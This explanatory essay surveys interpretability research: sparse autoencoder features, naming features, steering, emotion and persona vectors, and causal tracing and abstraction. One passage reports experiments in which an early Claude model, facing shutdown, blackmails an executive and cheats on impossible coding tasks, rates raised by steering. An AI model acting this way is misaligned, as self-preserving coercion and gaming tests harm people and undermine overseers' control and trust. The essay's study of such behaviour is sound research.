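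One experiment tested whether crowding could explain why autoencoders trained with different seeds find different features. It used 100 made-up features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them crowded into a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds found the other 80 almost every time, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Crowding is therefore enough to make features unstable, though unstable features in real models may have other causes too.

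Such experiments need made-up features because nobody has a list of the correct features for an ordinary language model. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers a compromise, a language model built around a known set of directions, so researchers can check whether a method recovers them.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, question whether concepts correspond to single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a ring, and those for colours on a curved surface. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so the model seems to use the ring.

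An autoencoder can cover a ring with several features, each active along one stretch of it. One random seed might produce a feature centred on Tuesday, and another a feature for the stretch between Monday and Tuesday. Bhalla and colleagues regard these as equally valid ways of dividing the same shape. They found that in practice autoencoders mix features for short stretches with features that cover much of the curve, so the curve is hard to recognise from any single feature. If they are right, some concepts have no elements of the kind Bain wanted, because nothing in the ring determines how many pieces to divide it into or where to divide it.

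### Dividing the weights

Sparse autoencoders divide up a network's activations, the results of its calculations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead divided up the weights used in those calculations. They split each table of weights in a small language model, with four layers and 67 million weights, into a sum of many simple pieces. They trained the pieces so that as few as possible would matter for any given input, and the others could be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, with little effect on the model's predictions. Training included an automatic adversarial search for the combinations of removals that did the most damage.

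This last requirement works against feature splitting. Suppose that a piece adds 1 to some activation whenever a text contains a quotation. A method that favors narrow features might replace it with ten copies, each for a different kind of quotation. For a given text, the nine unneeded copies may be left on or taken out, and if all nine are left on, the ten copies together add 10 instead of 1.

The researchers tried four limits on the number of pieces, the largest eight times the smallest, and the model ended up using between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces each time. For comparison, they trained transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict what a layer will do to its input. When they made a transcoder's dictionary eight times larger, it used nearly all the added capacity. In the small dictionary, 57 per cent of the features had more than one match in the large one, compared with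 2.7 per cent for the pieces of weights.

The pieces also did not match the programmers' divisions. In the attention layer that the researchers studied most closely, every piece that determined which earlier tokens to attend to was spread across more than one head.

To test the effect of changing the seed, Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece from one run with the most similar piece from another. The average similarity of the directions was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training and 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. So the pieces depend a good deal on the seed but hardly on how many the researchers allow, whereas transcoders depend a good deal on the number allowed but hardly on the seed. A method that had found a network's only natural parts should pass both tests. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is only one correct set. They suggest that networks may learn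 so well partly because a task has many good solutions, and that a network may likewise have many equally faithful decompositions.

### Whether the parts have to be unique

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try dictionaries of several sizes and use whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition". On this view, features can be useful even if they are not natural components of the network.

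Williams and colleagues defend a more general version of this reply. They object to the assumption of a "One True Decomposition" and point out that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the correct level. Which level matters most depends on what the biologist wants to explain. Williams and colleagues therefore think feature splitting is not necessarily a defect, and that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

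This is a good answer to feature splitting. One feature for base64 and three for its letters, digits and encoded text can both be right, because they describe the same thing at different levels of detail. It answers the results about seeds less completely, because two dictionaries of the same size, from the same data, are not at different levels. Both can be right if they are like the surveyors' two sets of directions. But the dictionaries from the random copy of GPT-2 also differed from one another, and they did so because the model had learned nothing. A researcher therefore needs some evidence that several decompositions of a model describe the same thing before accepting them.

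How much uniqueness matters also depends on the task. An engineer who wants a model to talk less about football needs only one feature that has this effect. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to check that the model will never lie. That would require a complete list, and the results about seeds show that a feature's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Which features a dictionary contains also depends on the text used to train the autoencoder. According to Sharkey and colleagues, dictionaries trained on ordinary text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on conversations did.

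## Psychological names for parts of language models

A sparse autoencoder numbers its features but does not name them. Feature 4,127, for example, is a direction in the model's activation space, with a record of how active it was on each piece of text, and someone has to decide whether to call it "refusal" or "anger". When there are millions of features, researchers usually have another language model choose the names.

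### How a feature gets its label

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and collect the passages on which the feature is most active.
2. A person or a language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. Another language model, which sees only the description, predicts how active the feature will be on new text. The label's score is the agreement between the predictions and the real activations. Researchers often measure this as a correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

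*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys a fast-growing body of such work, covering neurons and attention heads as well as features. Anthropic scored the features of a small model this way and had a person rate features and neurons without knowing which were which. Features scored higher than neurons on both tests.

A label that fits only the passages it came from will get a low score on new ones, so this test, unlike Gall's methods, can count against a name. But a high score shows less than one might think. Suppose that a feature has the label "anger" and that researchers test it on six passages:

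| Passage | Real activation | Prediction from "anger" |
|---|---|---|
| a customer yelling at a clerk | 9 | 9 |
| two brothers in a shouting match | 8 | 8 |
| a warning shouted up a stairwell | 3 | 0 |
| a crowd cheering a goal | 3 | 0 |
| a recipe for soup | 0 | 0 |
| a railway timetable | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.94, although the label accounts for only two of the four passages on which the feature is active. The label "raised voices" would cover all four. The score is high because the current label matches the strongest activations, but weak activations may be much more common in ordinary text. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a feature named "God" that was also active on vaguely religious passages and on unrelated ones.

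The score also doesn't measure the feature's effects. If the feature in the table makes an apology more likely, a researcher who looked only at its effects would call it "apologising". Some automatic labels are also bad. *Reify This* (The Ideas Letter, 2026), a hostile essay on interpretability, mentions a sentence about Homer's epic journey that received the label "numeric values and related words". Anyone who read that label would reject it, but there are millions of labels, too many for people to read them all.

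### Testing a label by steering

Researchers can test a feature's effects by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to a network's activations, or subtracting it, to change the output. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the direction, the network continues its calculation from *h* + α*v* instead of *h*. The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α subtracts the direction. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that this change is temporary, unlike a change to the model's weights.

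In May 2024, Anthropic reported a feature in its language model Claude that was active on pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and on the bridge's name in English, Chinese and Tagalog. When researchers held this feature at a fixed value and asked Claude what it was, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, explains that finding a pattern that goes with a concept does not show that a model uses the concept. He can't read German well enough to recognise a verb, but a mind-reader who knew German could still find a pattern in his brain that occurs whenever he sees one, by piecing together his reactions to combinations of letters. The mind-reader, not Goedecke, would be supplying the knowledge of German verbs. In the same way, a powerful enough program can find a pattern in a model for almost any concept,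 even one the model doesn't use. Goedecke therefore advises against trusting a pattern until someone has boosted or reduced it and seen what happens.

The Golden Gate Bridge is an easy case because people agree on which text is about it. For a psychological name, researchers also have to decide what behaviour it predicts and whether a plainer name would predict the same behaviour.

### Units for language

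Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the neuroscientists' language localiser to language models, and picked out the units whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to invented words. They then removed these units, about one per cent of the total. According to EPFL, the Swiss university where AlKhamissi works, the models could no longer write coherent text and did badly on language tests. Removing randomly chosen units had no such effect. AlKhamissi was surprised that so few units, probably under a hundred, mattered so much.

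"Familiar text" might be as accurate a name for these units as "language". The letter combinations in real sentences are more common than those in invented words, and real sentences are also easier to predict. Fedorenko and her colleagues supported the name "language regions" by showing that the regions responded little to arithmetic or music. A similar test is harder to run on a language model, because it does arithmetic in text too. Researchers could try text that is predictable but hardly a sentence, such as the alphabet or the numbers from one to a hundred. If the units responded as strongly to that as to real sentences, "familiar text" would be the better name.

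The comparison with random units is also a rather weak test. Units chosen because they respond strongly to sentences are probably more active than average on any ordinary text, so removing them would do more damage whatever their function. A fairer comparison would remove units that are just as active but show no preference for sentences.

### Directions for emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "hostile" and "desperate". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers recorded the model's activations from the fiftieth token of each story onwards, when the emotion should have become apparent. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across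 all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. They call the resulting direction for each word an emotion vector.

They then tried the vectors on other text. In one test, a user writes that he has taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell. Only the number changed between versions, so the vectors were not just responding to words such as "terror".

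In another test, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between pairs of them. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that the model tended to choose also tended to activate vectors such as "blissful".

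Steering showed that this was more than a correlation. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed the name of an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen over a rival half the time would now be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". The researchers steered with 35 vectors. The more closely a vector's activity had correlated with the model's choices beforehand, the more steering with that vector changed those choices (the correlation was 0.85).

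In one test, the model plays an email assistant in a company and learns from the mail that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that the model resorted to blackmail in 22 per cent of trials. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила «эмоциональные векторы» в Claude и научилась управлять ими* reports that adding the "desperate" vector raised the figure to 72 per cent. In programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the same vector raised the rate of cheating from 5 to 70 per cent. Adding the "calm" vector reduced both blackmail and cheating. The blackmail trials used an early version of the model, and the version that Anthropic released rarely behaves this way.

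The "desperate" vector affects more than tone. When researchers steered with it, the model sometimes cheated in a methodical, unemotional style, so "text in which someone sounds desperate" is too narrow a description. Another candidate is "no acceptable options left", which describes a situation rather than a feeling. It predicts both blackmail and cheating, and seems to fit these results just as well as "desperate" does. To separate it from plain urgency, researchers could compare a hopeless situation with plenty of time and a race the model has a good chance of winning.

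The results for the "angry" vector better support the use of psychological names. At moderate strength it raised the rate of blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. This resembles anger, since furious people often do more harm than is in their interest. A direction that represented bad behaviour in general might have produced more blackmail instead.

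Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour modelled on that of people under the influence of an emotion, and they do not claim that Claude feels anything. They found that a vector represents whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, not the emotions of any one character, so "afraid" in the Tylenol test may concern the user or the worried reply about to follow. The "loving" vector was active in all twelve of the everyday situations they tried, including a break-in and a colleague who takes credit for someone else's work. They connect this with Claude's tendency to give sympathetic replies, and "sympathetic reply coming" would be a plainer name for the vector.

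Fernando (2026), in *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies*, points out that a conversation about Paris makes a model's representations of food more active but does not make the model hungry. This is a fair warning about the Tylenol test, in which researchers only observed the vectors, but it applies less well to the steering experiments. If boosting a food vector made a model interrupt a conversation about tax to ask for food, "functional hunger" would be a defensible name for the result, even though the model would have no bodily need for food.

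### Directions for character traits

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for traits including "evil", "sycophancy" and "hallucinating" in language models. According to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*, they compared a model's activations when it displayed a trait with its activations when it did not. Anthropic describes the resulting persona vectors as patterns that control a model's character traits and as "loosely analogous to parts of the brain". Combe's list of phrenological faculties included Love of Approbation, which is similar to sycophancy.

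These names imply more than the method requires. A sycophant agrees with people because he wants them to like him, but a direction that makes a model agree with its users could represent only agreement, without anything like a wish to please. Researchers could test whether the "sycophancy" vector is as active when the model correctly confirms a user's claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia as when it wrongly confirms that Sydney is. If it is, the name should be "agreement". Similarly, the "hallucinating" vector might represent giving precise details, whether true or false.

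Steering with persona vectors works, but The Decoder reports that it also makes the model less intelligent. Either the vectors contain something besides the traits, or changing activations in this way disturbs other processes. Subtracting the "evil" vector may therefore change more than the trait it is named for.

Researchers did make one useful prediction with the vectors. They searched collections of real conversations for examples that would push a model towards one of the traits if it trained on them. VentureBeat reports that this search turned up some examples that did not look obviously harmful to people and that a language model acting as judge had failed to flag. Finding these examples required more than a new name for what everyone could already see in the text.

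So far such successes have been modest. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, supports the field but says it has not come close to making AI safe. His example is an extremely sycophantic version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and corrected it by changing the model's later training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found it by looking inside the model.

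### A workspace for words

Some names come from a theory of the mind instead of a list of traits. In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, whose title refers to global workspace theory. The theory holds that the brain contains many specialised processes that mostly work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it.

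The researchers looked for something similar with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. They measured how a slight change to the activations at one layer affects the final layer, both for the same token and for later ones:

*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the list of activations at layer ℓ for token *t*, and *t*′ is the same token or a later one. The average covers many tokens in a thousand texts. Since the model calculates its next word from the final layer, *J*(ℓ) gives a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "France" makes the model, on average, more likely to produce "France" at some point. Without averaging, a change might favour a word only because of the subject of one text.

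When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, it only counted. But in the middle layers, the lens picked out the words "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the instructions nor the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues list five properties of conscious information in people. We can report it, we can call it to mind or dismiss it at will, we reason with it, we can use it for many different tasks, and it is only a small part of what the brain is processing. They chose their directions because they had the first property, then found evidence that they also had the other four. For example, Anthropic says that once the direction for "France" is active, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers suppressed all such directions, the model still produced fluent, grammatical text but struggled with more complex reasoning.

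The first property follows from the method, since the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. The usefulness of the directions for many tasks also depends partly on the method, because the lens favours directions that affect later words in a wide range of texts. The result of suppressing them is more impressive. The model still produced fluent text but lost much of its reasoning, whereas one would expect a model without its directions for words to lose fluency first.

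A computer engineer might call this a common data format. Early layers leave intermediate results in a form that many later parts of the network can read, and this form is close to the one the model uses for words. This plainer description accounts for the experiments with "France" and the effects of suppression. It also accounts for the researchers' boldest prediction, because if reasoning and speech share a format, training one should affect the other. They predicted that they could change how a model behaves by training it on what it would say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The training improved the model's behaviour even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement.

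"Workspace" implies more than "common format", mainly because in the theory, items compete for limited space and the winner suddenly takes over, which its supporters call ignition. Gurnee and colleagues found a limited capacity and some competition, but they do not know whether anything like ignition occurs. They also point out that the brain's workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth, whereas the sharing they observed happens in a single pass through the layers. They therefore claim that the model has many of a workspace's functions but only some of its structure.

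Anthropic asked two of the scientists who developed the theory, Dehaene and Naccache, for their opinion. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that they had exchanged views with one of the researchers while the work was in progress, and that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Consulting a theory's developers is a better way to borrow a name from it than most, but their involvement makes their commentary less independent. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an openly available model, concludes that the result shows neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

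### Attention heads and stages of thought

Researchers have also sorted attention heads by the parts of human thinking they might correspond to. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) arranges heads into stages modelled on how people solve problems, from recalling knowledge to preparing an answer. The paper notes that the stages may overlap, as Jeffrey said of benevolence and the love of children. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) looks for the roles that different heads play in reasoning. If the title of *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head? Not the Ones that Compute* (2026) is right, a head's resemblance to something in people is a poor guide to whether it does the computation.

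The most successful name for a type of head, "induction head", is hardly psychological. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Pemberton" and the model has just read "Mrs", the head makes "Pemberton" more likely. Describing this operation is more useful than calling it "short-term memory" or "expectation", because readers can then predict what the head will do with any text, including a repeated string of random letters. Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better designs for a different type of language model.

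### Whether the categories came first

Apart from induction heads, most of these names existed before anyone looked inside a model. AlKhamissi took his from neuroscience, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of emotion words, and the basic Jacobian lens can find only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a feature as a representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, so a component that matches no such concept does not count as a feature. *The Anthropic Problem*, a critical essay on the emotion research, criticizes the company for studying AI emotions "by looking for human ones".

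The complaint is right about how the search began. If Sofroniew and colleagues had asked for stories about characters in 171 kinds of hat, they would have found 171 hat vectors. They found 171 emotion vectors because their list had 171 emotions, so the count isn't evidence of how many emotions, functional or otherwise, the model has. Sofroniew and colleagues say their method would work for many other concepts, including physical soreness and hunger.

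But the hat vectors would probably not have changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. Researchers choose the words, but not the results of steering with the corresponding vectors. The classification objection therefore applies more to the list of names than to the experiments that use it. The experiments cannot show that the list divides the model's processes correctly. For example, "desperate" and "afraid" may share one mechanism, and "angry" may cover two.

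Features from a sparse autoencoder are a partial exception, because the procedure finds the directions before anyone names them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that autoencoders are good for finding unknown concepts but less effective for acting on known ones, which they think explains the disappointing results of some earlier work. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind had made autoencoders a lower priority that March. A feature that nobody was looking for can suggest a new category, as the brain measurements did in the case of the fighting boys. However, the label still has to use existing words, and a labelling model will mislabel the feature if it can't find a suitable one.

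Defenders of psychological names can reply that a name's origin does not matter if the name is useful. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests that it may be practical to reason about models as if they had emotions. Goedecke makes a similar case, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that beliefs are real enough if talking about them lets us predict what people do. We can tell that one waiter is more obsequious than another without knowing which patterns in a human brain correspond to being obsequious. Goedecke thinks we should speak about models in the same way, and count a pattern inside one as real only so far as it helps us predict.

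By that standard, "desperate" works well as a name, because someone who knew only the word could have guessed that adding the vector would lead to more cheating on impossible tasks. But "no acceptable options left" would have led to the same guess, so the result favours both names over "cheerful" without favouring either over the other. A psychological name is justified when it leads to a correct prediction that a plainer name would not have led to, and the behaviour of the "angry" vector at high strength may be an example.

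A name should also remain accurate outside the study that introduced it. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) says that researchers largely stopped reading single neurons partly because their lists had no stated threshold for counting a neuron as responding to a concept, and because the readings did not transfer between studies. The paper proposes stating beforehand which texts a reading covers, what unit it is in, and when others may rely on it. Few psychological labels for features come with such precise specifications.

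### Comparisons with older sciences

*Reify This* compares the interpretation of sparse autoencoders to early intelligence testing rather than phrenology. Psychologists such as Charles Spearman gave people many tests, found that the scores tended to rise and fall together, and used factor analysis to summarise them in a single number, *g*. They then treated *g* as a thing in the head that caused the scores. The essay calls this reification. It argues that a sparse autoencoder is a modern form of factor analysis that finds patterns in whatever numbers it receives, and that researchers then mistake the patterns for concepts. On this view, automatic labelling automates the mistake, as when Anthropic had Claude label Claude's own features.

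This is a strong criticism of the step from a pattern to a name. It is weaker against steering, because researchers can change a feature and observe the effect, which Spearman could not do with a person's *g*. *Reify This* treats the Golden Gate experiment as a carefully picked example of control, not of understanding. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) write that feature extraction would be one of the most promising routes to human oversight of AI if it succeeded. Control might be enough for oversight, but only if it worked for features in general, and one example is little evidence that it does.

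Other critics cite a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. They found "active" spots in its brain because they had deliberately left out the usual correction for making thousands of comparisons. *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion, draws the same comparison with experiments in which autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in networks with random weights. One participant replies that the results are valid but that the way the researchers labelled the features partly explains them. He also suspects that autoencoders often learn about the text and not the model, which would explain why a random network can yield a sensible label. If a feature is active on every passage that contains the word "rage", a labelling model may call it "anger" even if the network has learned nothing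 about anger.

Potts thinks critics should judge the field claim by claim rather than dismiss it all. He notes that people built these networks, that they are closed systems, and that biologists have not given up on the much harder task of understanding living things. Goedecke adds that it is just as hard to tell whether a pattern in a human brain is really there or is imposed by the observer, and that few people take this as a reason to stop studying brains. Neither reply would justify a bad label, but a researcher who doubts that a feature represents anger can test the label by subtracting the feature and giving the model a prompt that would be expected to provoke anger.

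## What interventions show about a proposed match

Phrenologists could only compare heads with characters. If kind people tended to have a bump on the upper forehead, nobody could give an unkind man the same bump and see whether he became kinder. Researchers can run a similar test on an artificial network by changing one activation, rerunning the network on the same input, and attributing any difference in the output to the change. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count this ability as an advantage over research on the human brain. They report that "mechanistic" research, in the strictest sense, must find causes inside a network that lead from its input to its output.

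Interventions remove one weakness of phrenology. A bump on the skull may correlate with kindness by chance, or because both depend on something else. If an experimenter alters a component of a network and the output changes, the component made a difference to the output. But interventions do not fully answer Bascom, because researchers still have to work out what the component does.

### Donkey Kong transistors

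Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscientists' methods to a system that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer; an early Atari games console used an almost identical one. Others had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or tiny switches, are connected. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate every transistor while the chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as three kinds of behaviour.

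"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" imitated brain damage by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checking whether the system got far enough to draw the first picture of each game.

| Result of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| all three games failed | 1,560 |
| two games failed | 200 |
| only one game failed | 186 |
| no game failed | 1,565 |

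(These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that 186 transistors each serve a single game, or that one of them is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors belong to circuits that do much simpler things, such as adding. An adder adds two binary digits and works out whether to carry a one. Suppose that a certain transistor matters only when the chip carries a one into the eighth place, and that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that does this before its first picture. Among the three games, only Donkey Kong would fail without the transistor, but so would a payroll program that needed the same carry.

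The name "Donkey Kong transistor" therefore leads to false predictions about other programs. It doesn't explain anything about Donkey Kong either, because it only restates the finding that the game fails without the transistor. Young's comparison with Molière's physician applies here too, although this time the experiment has established a real cause.

Jonas and Kording thought their experiment would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. A transistor whose loss spoiled additions, but not the copying of numbers, would have been a good candidate for part of an adder. But researchers must already suspect that the chip adds before they can plan such an experiment. Jonas and Kording likewise write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them. Todd and Bowman had made much the same point about psychologists and physiologists.

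Recording the chip's activity was misleading too. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the dot most recently shown on the screen, much as some neurons respond to brightness. Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that the transistors they gave as examples were not directly related to brightness.

Damage can help identify what a component does if the component is the right size. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a hypothetical neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. All those that cannot display a picture have a damaged video card, so she concludes that the card is necessary for the display. She is right, and an engineer would describe the card's job in a similar way. But she still does not know how the card produces a picture, and she succeeded because the computer has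 a separate part for a job she had already thought of. She would have learned much less from a hundred computers with one broken transistor each.

### Where a language model keeps a fact

Language models can complete many factual sentences correctly. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", for example, GPT-2 XL predicts "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find where the model keeps such facts. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs:

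1. **Clean run.** They give the model the sentence and record all its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. **Restored run.** They add the same noise, but at one token and one layer they put back the activations from the clean run.

The effect of the restored activations is

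effect = P(Seattle, with noise and restoration) − P(Seattle, with noise only).

A large effect means the restored activations carried information about the fact. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of the neurons and the attention heads separately at that token, the neurons recovered up to 6.6 points and the heads only up to 1.6. They concluded that neurons in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name.

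To test this, they rewrote facts in a single layer with a method called ROME. It treats a table of weights *W* as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key *k*\* is the pattern of activations for "Space Needle", and the value *v*\* is a pattern that makes the model answer "Paris". ROME adds a correction Δ to the weights so that

(*W* + Δ)*k*\* = *v*\*,

and chooses Δ to disturb the layer's other memories as little as possible. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the answer the researchers wanted 99.8 per cent of the time. Tracing had pointed to the middle layers, and changing the weights there changed the answer, so the two results seemed to support each other.

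Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing and editing results agreed fact by fact. They used 652 facts that another model, GPT-J, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside the layers that people usually edited. If editing works by replacing what a layer stores, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for the facts that tracing placed there. Instead, they worked slightly worse for those facts (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers there was almost no relation. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

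These figures are partly due to how well ROME works. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. The last layer must therefore account for most of the variation, which leaves little for tracing to predict. But if researchers can write a new fact into almost any layer, a successful edit at layer 6 is hardly evidence that the old fact was stored there. Similarly, a clerk can redirect a company's letters by sticking new labels on the envelopes, even if the company keeps its addresses in an address book.

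Meng and colleagues had partly expected this. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, an edit at one layer could succeed even if the model kept the original fact at another. Hase and colleagues accepted tracing as a reasonable way to find where a model carries information about a fact, but not as a guide to choosing where to edit.

They then tried other kinds of editing, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. One kind closely imitated tracing, because it required the model to give the correct answer despite the noise. For this kind, the tracing results were somewhat related to editing success. But the choice of layer mattered much more, and researchers would have done better to ignore the tracing and always edit an early or middle layer.

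Tracing and ROME both remained in use. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to a language model with a different design. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) described ROME and its successors as relying on tracing, and used tracing to choose which layer of a small two-layer model to edit. This use is defensible. Hase and colleagues showed that the tracing result for an individual fact does not help in choosing where to edit that fact, but they did not dispute that editing works well in the region where tracing effects are largest on average.

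### Swapping activations

A proposed match can easily pass a test of whether an intervention changes the network's output. Predicting what the output will change to is a harder test. In causal abstraction, researchers write down a simple algorithm they think the network follows, then test whether interventions on the network have the effects the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for describing networks and warns against "just-so" stories unrelated to how a network really works.

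The definition requires a map that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the map meets two conditions. First, every state of the algorithm must correspond to some state of the network. Second, intervening on the network and then translating its state must give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

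Suppose that a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. A researcher thinks that it first works out *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*, and that a certain group of units holds *S*. She can test this with an interchange intervention:

1. She runs the network on 4, 7 and 5 and records the activations of the group. If she is right, they stand for *S* = 11.
2. She runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the group's activations with the recorded ones.
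3. She compares the network's output with the algorithm's. With *S* = 11 and *c* = 3, the algorithm gives 14.

If she is wrong about what the units hold, the output will usually be a different number:

| What the group of units holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| *a* only | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| *b* + *c* | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| the total | 16 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 |

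Removing the units would have been much less informative, because it could have spoiled the answer in any of the first four cases.

The researcher then repeats the test with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. If the outputs match for 930 of 1,000 pairs, the accuracy is 93 per cent. The baseline for comparison is the accuracy of guessing, which is about 50 per cent if the only possible answers are yes and no and each is correct half the time.

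Often no separate group of units holds the quantity the researcher has in mind. Suppose a layer's three units hold *a*, *b* and *c*. None of them holds *S*, but the researcher can also describe the layer by *a* + *b* (which is *S*), *a* − *b* and *c*. For the input 1, 2 and 3, these are 3, −1 and 3. She replaces the first with 11 from the other run, which gives 11, −1 and 3. Converted back, the original units now hold 5, 6 and 3. The next layer adds them and gets 14, as predicted.

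An alignment map is the rule for describing the layer in new terms. It must be reversible so that researchers can swap part of the new description and then convert back. The map in this example is linear because it only adds and subtracts fixed multiples of the activations. Researchers usually let an automatic procedure adjust a linear map until the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. They then measure the accuracy on examples the procedure has not used.

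### Maps that fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, given these assumptions:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as the possible English texts do.
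2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about which input it received.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match all the algorithm's steps.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. Because the activations identify the input, the map can treat each input as a separate case. After a swap, it only has to convert back to activations that make the rest of the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. In the addition example, the map would not need to find *S* anywhere. It could identify the two inputs, compute the required answer, 14, and produce activations that make the network output 14. The map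 would then be doing the addition, and the test would show almost nothing about how the network adds.

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether it could. In one experiment, a small three-layer network learned to decide whether the first two of four items match if and only if the last two do. One algorithm for this checks both pairs and then compares the results. With linear maps, the algorithm's accuracy fell considerably in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the intermediate results are easier to find earlier in the network. With more complicated maps, accuracy was close to perfect in all three layers. The most complicated map reached over 80 per cent accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

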